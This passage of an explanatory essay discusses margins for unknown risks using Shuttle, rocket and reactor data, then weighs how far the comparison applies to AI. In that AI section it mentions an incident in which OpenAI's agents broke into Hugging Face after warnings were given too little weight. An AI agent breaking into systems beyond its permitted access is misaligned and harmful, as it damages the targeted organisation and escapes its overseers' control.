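Suppose engineers design a new crewed capsule under significant time pressure, and the hazards on their list add up to a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew. With a multiple of 4, the margin is 4 in 500 and the total risk is 5 in 500, or 1 in 100. If NASA's limit were 1 in 150, the capsule would pass on its known risk but fail once the engineers added the margin. To pass, they would have to cut the known risk to 1 in 750.

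Data from other systems suggest that margins of this size are reasonable. Across 19 rocket systems, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The 1975 study of reactor accidents predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but there were three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the three to a known risk. Three accidents are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

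The exact multiples are less certain. Each depends mainly on one rocket programme, and the authors already knew how often each rocket had failed when they described the conditions that produced it. The rule that a system needs no margin after 125 flights also seems optimistic, since *Columbia* was lost on the Shuttle's 113th flight.

A multiplier also depends on engineers reporting all the hazards they know about. If the capsule's engineers left out half the risk they knew about, their estimate would fall to 1 in 1,000 and the total, with the margin, to 1 in 200, so the capsule would pass. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' estimate by five would have given 1 in 20,000, still far too low.

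Feynman used a method that depends less on the list. The Shuttle's engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least about a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers already knew about.

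Benjamin and colleagues estimate actual risk as a multiple of known risk because they think work on known hazards often reduces unknown ones too. After *Columbia*, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped it find damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. A repair that prevents only one specific accident doesn't reduce other risks in this way. The wider benefit of some safety work is another reason the gap between estimated and actual risk need not grow as companies solve known problems.

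### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel is between the warnings about the seals and those at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases people had noticed a hazard, but the work continued, and those who could have stopped it gave the warnings too little weight. Advanced AI systems also have several of the features that Benjamin and colleagues associate with large margins, including new technology, time pressure and designs scaled up beyond their makers' experience. But none of the researchers' data come from AI, so their multiples are at most a reason to expect that known risks understate the total.

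An AI company may also have no probability estimate to multiply. The Shuttle's engineers could estimate the probability of one clearly defined disaster per flight. OpenAI's capability thresholds are not probabilities of harm, and a chatbot can cause many kinds of harm, with no obvious unit like a flight for measuring the risk.

The largest difference between the Shuttle and AI is that NASA kept flying essentially the same vehicle. In the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the risk of failure typically halved after about 40 flights because engineers removed each new cause when it appeared. AI companies replace their models much sooner, and each new model may bring hazards of its own. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) found a similar problem with Centaur, an upper stage for rockets, where design changes caused several of the failures. Each configuration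 also improved in its own pattern, which an average for the whole family hid.

Experience with earlier models can make a new one more reliable, however. Engineers developed the Delta rocket from Thor, which had failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. They replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and Delta's first flights brought few surprises. An AI model that differs little from its predecessor may benefit in the same way, but experience will be less useful if the new model can do things that no earlier model could.
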